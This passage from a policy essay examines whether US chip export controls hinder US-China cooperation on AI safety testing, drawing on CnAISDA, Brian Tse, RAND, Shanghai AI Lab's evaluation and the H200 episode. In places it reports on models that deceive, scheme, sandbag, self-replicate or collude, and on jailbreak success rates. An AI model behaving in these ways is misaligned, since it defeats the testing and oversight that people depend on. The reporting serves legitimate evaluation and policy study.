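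CnAISDA does not test frontier models itself, though several members do, including Shanghai AI Lab. Fu said that the network had government support, but it was unclear which ministry, if any, backed it. CnAISDA would therefore be a useful first contact for a foreign institute that wanted to compare test results, but the institute would have to do the technical work with one of the network's members.

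At the launch, the founders circulated a document with six proposals. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and the safety institutes to share good practice and discuss common risks. They asked scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". They also proposed international expert panels to assess risks, and exchanges of research and technical tools. The document contains no complaint about chips or export controls. The founders wrote that countries had shown a strong will to cooperate on safety "despite geopolitical tensions", a more hopeful assessment than Fu gave the same week.

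One of their aims was for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, which is difficult once developers have published them for anyone to download. This aim is in some tension with Fu's defence of open source.

The new association had poor prospects in Washington. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final statement, which China and more than sixty others supported. The director of the American safety institute had resigned soon after the change of president, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its functions. American policymakers also feared that technical cooperation would help China develop AI with military uses, and some in Congress proposed restricting joint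 research.

Cooperation also faced a trade restriction, because the US Commerce Department had placed the Beijing Academy of AI, one of CnAISDA's eight founders, on its Entity List. Singer and colleagues think this could make it harder still to deal with CnAISDA's members. The listing affects cooperation more directly than anything in Fu's speech, because an American institution has to consider the law before it works with a listed organisation. But the Entity List is separate from the rules on what chips China may buy, so loosening those rules would not remove the academy from the list. Singapore, which has no such list to observe, has worked with the academy on adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

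Observers can also overrate how much Beijing wanted to cooperate on catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues believe that several of CnAISDA's founders genuinely fear such risks, but that the Party may support the body more because it wants a place in international discussions. They also describe safety practices reaching China without a treaty. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, endorsed voluntary commitments similar to those companies had made at Seoul. They agreed to set up safety teams and test their models rigorously, though nobody can enforce the promises. Chinese institutions can evidently adopt foreign safety ideas while the chip controls are in force. The commitments are little evidence of whether they could also exchange sensitive test results with Americans, which requires much more trust.

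### Shanghai, July 2025

Singer and colleagues had expected the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July to give an early sign of CnAISDA's domestic influence. China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference. IDAIS also met in Shanghai that month, and its participants issued a consensus statement on keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions and under human control.

They asked for frontier AI developers to be required to give assurances that their systems are safe, for governments to agree on verifiable global red lines, and for the world to invest in research on AI that is safe by design. None of these requests concerns who may buy chips. Verifying red lines could one day mean inspecting data centres and their processors, but a scientist could support that whether or not America sells chips to China.

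Tse cites the agreement at IDAIS that frontier models increasingly deceive and scheme. The Shanghai statement is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists could still agree about these dangers in the third year of the controls.

### Brian Tse on Chinese safety policy

In a Time op-ed on China's attention to AI safety, published on 13 August 2025, Tse drew most of his evidence from Chinese policy. Xi had chaired a Politburo study session in April that warned of "unprecedented" risks, and the national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. Tse wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of the year than in the previous three years combined, and that the number of technical papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. He called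 the lapse of official talks a missed opportunity.

The evidence shows that China pays attention to AI safety, but it is weaker on catastrophic risk because much Chinese regulation has other targets. Singer and colleagues note that the safety assessments required under the 2023 rules on generative AI are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content. A company can comply with a safety rule by removing forbidden political answers from its chatbot without doing anything to stop the model from helping someone make a pathogen.

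Tse acknowledged this in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, released on 18 October. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must register it, test it for 31 risks and let the regulator try it before release. National standard-setters have also published guidance on loss of control and on biological and cyber misuse, but as far as he knew it was not binding. The vast majority of Chinese companies had published no test results on those dangers. He thought that complying with existing rules made them less willing to take additional measures.

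The host, Nathan Labenz, asked Tse about Amodei's criticism that R1 was the least guarded model Anthropic had tested on questions about biological weapons. Tse did not deny the weakness, but answered that there are many risks and that nobody should judge a country on one measure. He said Concordia AI's own tests showed that newer DeepSeek models refused harmful biological requests far more often than the earlier version, which had refused about 11 percent. The newer ones were around the median for all models tested.

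### Tse on chips and export controls

In the same interview, Tse did argue that export controls harm cooperation. He raised the subject himself when Labenz asked whether people in China feared secret American AI projects, as many Americans fear Chinese ones. Tse saw less "fear and paranoia" in China, but said the Chinese AI industry views the controls as an attempt to stifle the country's progress and keep America ahead.

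He said this had created resentment. Much of the restricted computing power serves civilian purposes such as medical diagnosis, so the controls could deny ordinary Chinese people a better life. He thought they also created "a bottleneck for addressing some of the shared concerns", including the risks of advanced AI. He called the controls "perhaps one of the most significant issues preventing, at least from the Chinese perspective," common ground and possible cooperation with the United States.

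Tse's remarks are a much better source for the argument than Fu's speech, which did not mention chips. He has spent his career on catastrophic risk, and he explicitly connected the controls to it. But he hedged with "perhaps" and "from the Chinese perspective", and stopped well short of saying that cooperation is impossible. Elsewhere in the interview he welcomed the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and made much the same proposals as in Seoul without asking for chips in return.

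He was speaking for himself in a long conversation, not for Concordia AI. The organisation's newsletter on early 2025 mentions the controls once, in passing, as something China criticises.

He named no meeting that failed or joint test that fell through because of the controls. He also reported plenty of goodwill in China, where he felt "pretty mainstream" promoting international cooperation and conference organisers worked hard to attract foreign experts. People can resent American policy and still welcome American researchers, but then the harm he describes should show up mainly in what officials will approve, and he offered no evidence about that.

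Tse and Amodei also differ over how the controls affect civilians. Amodei wants Chinese patients to benefit from AI but wants to deny China's armed forces an advantage. Tse argues that the same chips serve both. A limit on how many chips enter the country therefore cannot easily exempt hospitals. This objection is serious, but it concerns fairness. It affects catastrophic risk only if resentment of the controls makes Beijing less willing to work on safety.

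The H20 chip complicates the story of Chinese resentment over export controls. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the American limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in 2025, then allowed it again, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying it. Tse said Chinese regulators suspected that the chip had hidden functions that could report its location or shut it down remotely. He also thought China was now more confident in its own chips and no longer wanted to depend on American ones.

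If he is right, relaxing the controls may earn Washington less goodwill than their critics hope, since by 2025 Beijing distrusted some of the chips it was allowed to buy. Years of restrictions may have produced this distrust. If that is also true, the controls did damage that lifting them would not quickly repair.

Labenz thought Beijing's refusal was probably a mistake, because Western analysts expected American and Taiwanese firms to make over ten times as many AI chips as Chinese firms for about five years. Tse answered that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has abundant electricity, and that its companies were learning to train models more cheaply. They disagreed about how large a lead in AI capability the controls give the United States. The smaller that lead is, the harder it is to justify causing the resentment that Tse describes.

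Tse described a second way the controls might add to the danger. Labenz had asked him about a strategy proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which great powers threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any bid for AI dominance. Tse objected that nobody could say what would trigger such an attack. He said that to China, American talk of reaching human-level AI by 2027, combined with export controls, could already look like a race for a monopoly on superintelligence. He hoped that nobody would treat this as grounds for sabotage. The controls could therefore lead China to misread American intentions even if every channel between the two countries stayed open.

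## How chip controls affect joint testing and research

Brian Tse called the chip controls a bottleneck for work on shared dangers, but he did not name any joint test they had stopped. Another way to check his claim is to list what a joint test needs and see which of those things depend on chips.

American and Chinese laboratories could run a joint test without sharing a data centre or selling chips. Each could run the same tests at home and compare results with the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) would class this as coordination rather than collaboration. Two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

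### Definitions, tests, models and computing power

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists the resources any evaluation needs: compute, model access, test sets, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. To test AI together, two rival countries also need to agree on what they are testing for, and their researchers need to be able to meet.

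| What a joint test needs | Do chip controls affect it? | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions of risk | No | Different views of what "safety" covers |
| Test sets | No | Secrecy about questions and methods |
| Access to models | No | Companies decide who gets access and how much |
| Compute to run the tests | Directly | Cost |
| People able to meet | Indirectly, through worse relations | Visas and official travel advice |
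| Permission to exchange results | Indirectly, through the wish to keep a lead | Other export rules |

Joint testing has to start with shared definitions, because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how testers classify risks and which tasks they set. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes this point. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the November report, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the contributors. It recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring whether countries could recognise each other's results. It also suggests jointly developed benchmarks and joint red teaming (adversarial testing). These proposals do not ask for any change to the chip rules. Brookings and Tsinghua also published their glossary of AI terms while the controls were in force, in August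 2024, and updated it in January 2026.

Published test sets are easy to share. Zeng's institute in Beijing has produced its own, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents as a framework for evaluating frontier risks. But a published test loses value if developers train their models on the questions, because scores then rise without the models improving. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep some questions secret, and sharing those requires trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that let someone run a test without seeing its contents.

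Most leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's R1, are open for download, while most leading American companies keep theirs closed. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) make much the same case for open release as Fu Ying did in Paris, and add that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Z.AI has an interest in saying so because it publishes open models, but the point is sound. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. American researchers can therefore examine many Chinese models thoroughly, while Chinese researchers can usually only send questions to American ones and study the answers. This gap results from American companies' choices about release, and selling China more chips would not close it. The June 2026 controls on AI models affect access much more directly than the chip rules do.

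Chip controls directly affect only compute, which testers need to run models. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, and many tests are small. Adan and colleagues examined African projects that included a medical imaging study run on a single consumer graphics card and a speech recognition study that took about 20 hours of processing on high-end Nvidia chips. When testers query a closed model over the internet, the developer's chips do most of the computing.

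Some tests of frontier models need much more compute. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial compute, and testing how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards requires retraining it. A Chinese laboratory with too few chips might also use them on products before safety tests. That would be a serious harm from the controls, and it may be part of what Tse meant by a bottleneck. But the shortage would slow safety testing in China whether or not Americans took part.

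### Shanghai AI Lab's test of eighteen models

The best evidence that Chinese evaluators could work under the controls comes from Shanghai AI Lab, the state-backed laboratory that helped found CnAISDA. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available before 10 July 2025, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Nine were American, eight Chinese and one French. Five of the American models were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

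The laboratory tested for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In the cyber tests, models had to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. In the self-replication tests, an agent had to set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. In other tests, the laboratory looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do.

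The laboratory set a red line for each risk, with a yellow line as an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk comes down.

No model reached the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were yellow for persuasion and green for self-replication and deception, though several reasoning models were yellow for the latter two. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted more detailed study before going further. It assigned no zone for collusion. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion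 and collusion.

A Foreign Affairs essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), presents the uncertain biological result as a positive finding, stating that Shanghai AI Lab "identified biological and chemical risks in most models". The lab's next update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), did not resolve the uncertainty because it covers five risks and leaves out biology and chemistry.

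The 2025 evaluation shows that a Chinese laboratory could test very large models in the third year of the controls, whether on its own machines or through developers' online services. It ran part of the work on Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's methods are converging with American and British ones, although Chinese developers in general have not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities. The evaluation did not need agreement from anyone outside China, so it is weaker evidence about whether China and the United States could work together.

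One of the 18 models was R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, American government researchers have tested the same version and found that it accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Evaluators in both countries therefore already have results for the same public model. As an easy first step, they could compare their methods and try to explain any differences, without buying chips or giving each other access to secret models.

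### Joint testing without China

Governments already test models together, but China does not take part. UK AISI (2026), the British institute that developed Inspect, lists ten members of the international network of safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network has published three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.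 Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

They also found that the institutes that led each exercise ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three, so national wealth does not explain the difference. Canada handled the Cantonese answers in the second exercise, so the network has tested models in a Chinese language without a Chinese institute.

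Whoever chooses the tasks and scoring tools strongly influences the result. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. This makes Cai Cuihong's objection to American test results as an international standard easier to understand. If China joined only to translate questions and label answers, other countries would still design the tests. A useful arrangement would need to give Chinese institutes some say over the methods, and the chip rules have no bearing on that.

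The United States did not take part in the third exercise, even though it was run among its own partners. This weakens the case for blaming the lack of US-China testing on resentment of the chip controls. The network then met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its mandate changed too.

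Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that the American move away from the word "safety" reflects a change in policy. In Li's view, "safety" suggests a danger that everyone shares, while "security" suggests an advantage over a rival. Li is partly right, but American officials have kept testing models, including DeepSeek's. The new wording probably harms diplomacy more than testing, because American officials now have less reason to describe a project with China as safety work.

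### Export law and safety tests

Exchanging results may also require permission under American export law. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain how permission can be required even when American companies test their own models inside the United States.

Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with military uses, including unpublished information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including technical data on biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Both have a deemed export rule, which treats giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's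 country. For example, an American tester in Washington who sends such information to a British colleague in California is exporting it to Britain under the rule.

In a good biosecurity test, testers try to draw out the kind of information that the rules control. They may ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, and they record what it produces. The rules exempt published information, but confidential test results generally don't qualify. A model trained only on public documents may still combine them into something new that the rules cover.

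A first licence can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure try to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that companies will leave out foreign experts or test less thoroughly. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". But the rules can also encourage testing, because a company may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners.

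The foreign experts in these examples come from friendly countries, and a Chinese partner would face more difficulty. The Commerce Department allows exports of some biological technology without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons and does not include China. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for safety testing but suggest it might cover only people from specified low-risk countries, which would probably exclude Chinese researchers. Commerce can also issue licences lasting several years for named foreign partners. If officials were willing to approve such a licence, it would suit a standing joint project better than repeated applications.

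These obstacles come from the controls on biological information rather than the chip controls. The same bureau administers both under the same regulations, so people can easily say that "export controls" obstruct safety testing without specifying which. That claim is well supported for biological information and much less so for chips. Even if Washington lifted every chip restriction, an American tester would still need permission to send a Chinese colleague a model's unpublished instructions for making ricin, and few people would want to remove that requirement. Sharing test scores and general descriptions of procedure should raise fewer problems if they don't reveal the dangerous details.

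### RAND and the locks on nuclear weapons

Washington may also refuse to share safety research because it fears helping China build better AI. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a January commentary from the American research organisation RAND, sets out this concern. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, can make a model respect freedom and equality or follow Communist Party ideology. Developers could use a test of a model's hacking skill to train it to hack better. In a few cases, research into how models work internally has also inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.

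A government that withholds chips to preserve its lead will be reluctant to share research that helps its rival do more with fewer chips. The controls may therefore hinder joint research by making the US more cautious, as well as by making China resentful. That caution could hinder research even if Beijing trusted Washington completely, so it gives the Chinese scholars' conclusion some support beyond their own argument about trust.

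RAND compares AI safety research to permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. American policymakers were more reluctant to share them with Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall danger. RAND similarly fears that safer AI could lead China to put its models into military systems before they are reliable enough.

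The analogy works well for the shared interest in preventing accidents, but less well for the technology. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas human feedback training is part of what makes a chatbot useful. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. RAND's concern therefore applies more strongly to some AI techniques than the nuclear example suggests. A procedure for reporting accidents or organising a test is more like a lock, since it can be explained without improving anyone's model.

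RAND's choice of human feedback is less convincing because the technique was already public in 2025. A group that included Yaodong Yang of Peking University had published its own version, called Safe RLHF, two years earlier. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what Americans know, but argues that even a few months' delay could matter. That is a reason to protect techniques only if they are unpublished.

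The comparison with Pakistan depends on whether a country would hold back without the safety technology. Chinese companies have not held back with their public models. DeepSeek released its models even though, according to the Foreign Affairs essay, standard jailbreaking methods drew harmful answers from them 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American models. Better safeguards for such models would therefore be mostly a gain. The concern is more serious for military AI, because commanders might well wait until a system is reliable before using it.

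RAND still recommends that the United States talk with China now about less technical subjects, such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It notes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on the locks, and that the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

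### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing four areas of research. For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that agreed protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

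Shared evaluation would be one of the harder kinds of cooperation even if the United States had never restricted chips. Testers need to know the most a model can do, and the methods for drawing out its best performance can also improve the product. Asking models to "think step by step", for instance, helped them in tests and later became part of how some reasoning models work. Testing for cyberattack capabilities may also require sensitive information, and a joint exercise may give outsiders privileged access to models. However, Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in jointly developing test questions or studying how reliable tests are.

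The Foreign Affairs essay suggests that American and Chinese experts share how they test models but not what the tests reveal. For example, they could discuss how to organise a red team without disclosing their best attacks. They could also compare content filters and other safeguards outside the model, but should leave out anything that requires access to its inner workings. Cai sets much the same limit from the Chinese side by rejecting intrusive audits of model weights. Companies in both countries would presumably welcome this limit because they have trade secrets to protect.

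Chip controls may matter more for verification than for ordinary testing. If two countries agreed to limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model, they would need a way to check compliance. Some proposals would build this check into the chips, which may require detailed knowledge of the hardware. Chinese regulators already suspected that Nvidia's H20 contained hidden functions, so they would be unlikely to trust an American checking device. As the controls push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips, China and the United States will also have less hardware in common. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals that would work with any type of chip, but these methods are still at an early stage.

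### Meetings and travel

Researchers from the two countries still meet. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS, visited Beijing and Shanghai. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua reports that Xiao Qian and experts from CnAISDA attended the Beijing meeting on 6 March (I-AIIG, 2026). Four days later the forum held a workshop at Fudan with Cai's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance and a research centre at Tongji University. The workshop was about domestic regulation and international coordination of frontier AI, according to the center's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026). Zhong (2026) writes in *Global AI Governance Workshop* that nearly twenty people came, including someone from a new evaluation company.

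Li, who has worked at the Fudan centre, cites the workshop as evidence that research cooperation has grown while cooperation between the governments has collapsed. The meetings, glossaries and joint statements Li lists do show that contact survived the chip controls. But the participants at Fudan compared rules and discussed coordination, which involves much less technical contact than testing a model together. Ordinary academic work may be better evidence of technical contact. Bucknall and colleagues found that China became the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and had remained so, although most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author.

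Travel is difficult in both directions. In May 2020, more than two years before the first chip controls, President Trump barred entry to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported China's military. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. These measures partly support the worry about travel that Xiao reported. The chip controls may have added to the suspicion on both sides, but each government also has its own reasons to keep its experts at home. A Chinese researcher who reaches an American laboratory is subject to the deemed export rule.

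Researchers can do much shared evaluation without travel by exchanging test designs and scores online. Testing for biological risk is harder to do remotely. The Foreign Affairs essay describes studies in which people with different levels of skill work in a secure laboratory, some with help from AI and some with only published literature, so that researchers can measure how much the AI helps. The two countries could discuss security for such studies and harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments. To run a study together, however, they would need scientists in the same building and permission to share their findings, which loosening the chip controls would not provide.

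## Whether chip controls are themselves a safety measure

Chip controls could make the world safer even if they obstruct some joint research, provided that holding back Chinese AI reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the lost cooperation increases it. Some Western researchers are so sure of this that they describe their work on the controls to Chinese colleagues as AI safety. Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks they should stop describing it that way.

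### Zilan Qian and her critic

Qian made her case in an essay called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". An American critic summarises it in a blog post replying to her, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*. Because the summary is by an opponent, it may leave out some of her reasoning.

According to the critic, Qian argues that Americans who treat export controls as an AI safety measure harm safety efforts in China and elsewhere. She describes researchers who showed their work on the controls to Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. She asks why people "so naturally think a person from China will help" with such research. This hurts the researchers' credibility. A Chinese scientist who hears that safety means keeping chips out of China may well wonder what the same American means by safety when proposing a joint test.

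This complaint is narrower than Sun Chenghao's and Brian Tse's because it concerns how researchers describe the controls. Even if Washington kept every restriction, researchers could fix much of the problem by calling the restrictions national security policy. Qian also has a wider concern about science as a whole, warning in *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the two countries will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

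The critic agrees that it is "folly" to expect Chinese help with export controls, because people who agree that only a few should hold powerful AI can still disagree about who those few should be. In the critic's view, researchers miss this when they reason that everyone wants to reduce existential risk, that the risk grows as advanced AI spreads, and that the controls slow the spread, so everyone should support the controls. The critic borrows a saying from Qian's essay, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's situation shapes what they think.

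The critic thinks this disagreement doesn't make the controls any less of a safety measure, because having fewer holders lowers the risk even if the excluded countries object. Qian and her critic are therefore partly answering different questions, since a policy can reduce a danger and still be a poor choice of common ground with the country it restricts.

The critic's case is weaker where it stretches "safety" to cover human rights abuses. The critic also hopes the controls will hinder mass surveillance and the protection of authoritarian regimes. These may be good reasons to withhold chips, but, as Qian warned, a Chinese official who learns that an American's idea of AI safety includes weakening his government will trust the next safety proposal less.

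The critic also argues that controls do not rule out engagement, because different organisations can handle each. The US government and RAND can work on controls while METR, an American group that tests frontier models, or Concordia AI talks to Chinese developers. Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe, and the critic finds it condescending to assume they would do nothing without Western help.

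Track 2 dialogues and IDAIS have survived, which supports this view for unofficial contact. The view is less convincing for official talks, where the same government has to both restrict chips and cooperate on safety. Concordia AI is also an awkward example, because its founder, Tse, criticizes the controls.

The critic concedes that current frontier models seem well below any dangerous threshold, so the safety reason for limiting Chinese ones is "not immediately clear". The critic also agrees with Qian that limiting them hampers engagement unnecessarily. That judgement could change quickly as models improve. Until it does, the critic is defending the controls mainly because of future systems, although the controls are already hampering engagement.

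### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The critic argues that controls and engagement belong together, as in nuclear policy. In the critic's view, the best approach is to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons while working with them on the safety of nuclear power and waste. The critic ranks prevention alone second and diplomacy without restrictions last.

A country can restrict a rival and cooperate with it at the same time. The United States limited exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still shared with the Soviets the basic designs of the locks on its nuclear weapons.

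Non-proliferation is a poor model for policy towards China. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and tries to stop other countries from joining them. China already builds frontier AI models too, so chip controls can only keep it behind the US, not stop it from having such models.

American policy towards the Soviet Union is a closer parallel. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, an article on Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls, describes how Washington regulated trade in scientific and technical knowledge to secure lead time over Moscow. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls as economic warfare, intended to reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the costs (Foreign Service Journal, 2025). Controls can meet Schelling's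 standard without making an AI accident less likely.

Non-proliferation also rests on a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Washington imposed the chip controls without any such agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026) treats the treaty as a possible model for negotiations on AI safety some years from now. The comparison fits those negotiations better than it fits the chip controls, because the United States and China might still reach an agreement.

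The critic proposes something like the civilian half of the nuclear bargain. The United States would stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to American computing over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The critic admits that Beijing would probably find this condescending. American policy has since gone in the opposite direction. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

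AI is also harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons, because anyone can copy a published model without making a chip. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. If they are right, controls can at most delay it.

### The H200 decision

Both sides of this dispute can test their views against President Trump's decision in December 2025 to partly reopen chip sales to China. Washington had previously presumed that it would refuse to license Nvidia's H200, but a rule published on 15 January 2026 introduced case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and a third party had to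 test the chips in the United States. The 25 percent charge also applied. None of these conditions required China to do anything about catastrophic risk.

The administration does not seem to have been trying to build trust either. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials wanted to slow China's drive to make its own chips, and thought they could do so while keeping the American lead if they held back Nvidia's newer models.

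By mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but none had arrived. One source told Reuters that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The Chinese government was reportedly worried that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* explains that the chips had to pass through American territory so that Washington could collect its share of the sale. This requirement added to the suspicion that already surrounded Nvidia's H20.

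In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped the shipments.

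This episode is discouraging for anyone who expects Beijing to respond to a lifted restriction with goodwill. But it is a weak test of whether easing the controls builds trust, because Washington charged for the chips, withheld the best ones and hoped to keep China dependent on American suppliers.

### Bargaining power or spoiled talks

The H200 decision set off an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on catastrophic risk. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, the user alesziegler tentatively defended the easing against commentators who thought it very bad. Alesziegler argued that if superintelligence might be near, the world needs an international pause in AI development, and that competition between the United States and China is probably the main obstacle to one. Both countries should therefore avoid hostile steps, especially in AI. On this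 view, slowing China makes sense only if one is confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and Chinese superintelligence would not, and alesziegler saw no basis for such confidence.

A participant who works on export controls replied that a pause requires leverage, because China will agree to one only if it would otherwise be losing the race. In this participant's view, Beijing has no reason to sign if Washington gives up its advantage in chips first, just as countries disarm under arms treaties rather than before them. The participant also thought that the diplomatic damage was already done, so easing the controls would give up what the United States had gained from them without winning back the trust lost since 2022.

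Anthropic also claims that an American lead makes it easier to engage China on safety. That lead is large. In Senate testimony in June 2026, David Feith estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, compared with about 6.89 million on the American side, at least forty times as many.

In reply, alesziegler accepted that controls create leverage but argued that a deal also needs trust. The United States already has plenty of leverage over China, while trust is scarce on both sides, so a policy that increases leverage at the expense of trust makes a deal less likely. Lost trust can be rebuilt. The United States and China were enemies in the Korean War, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations. Rescinding a hostile measure does not restore things to how they were, but it is better than continuing it.

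The same writer thinks Washington should first have offered China an international framework for regulating AI, and imposed controls only if Beijing refused, stating the reason openly. China would then have known what it had to do to get the controls lifted. The sanctions on Russia are clear in this way, since everyone knows they are a response to the invasion of Ukraine.

This is a strong point, because leverage is useful only to a government that intends to bargain with it. The Biden administration refused to bargain over the controls at Geneva. When the Trump administration relaxed the rules for the H200, it asked for money and security checks. Neither administration is known to have offered to ease chip controls in return for a commitment on AI safety. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 also makes it doubtful that it would concede much for older chips, although it might want Nvidia's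 newest ones more. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* also questions their value for bargaining and predicts that China will keep developing advanced AI despite them.

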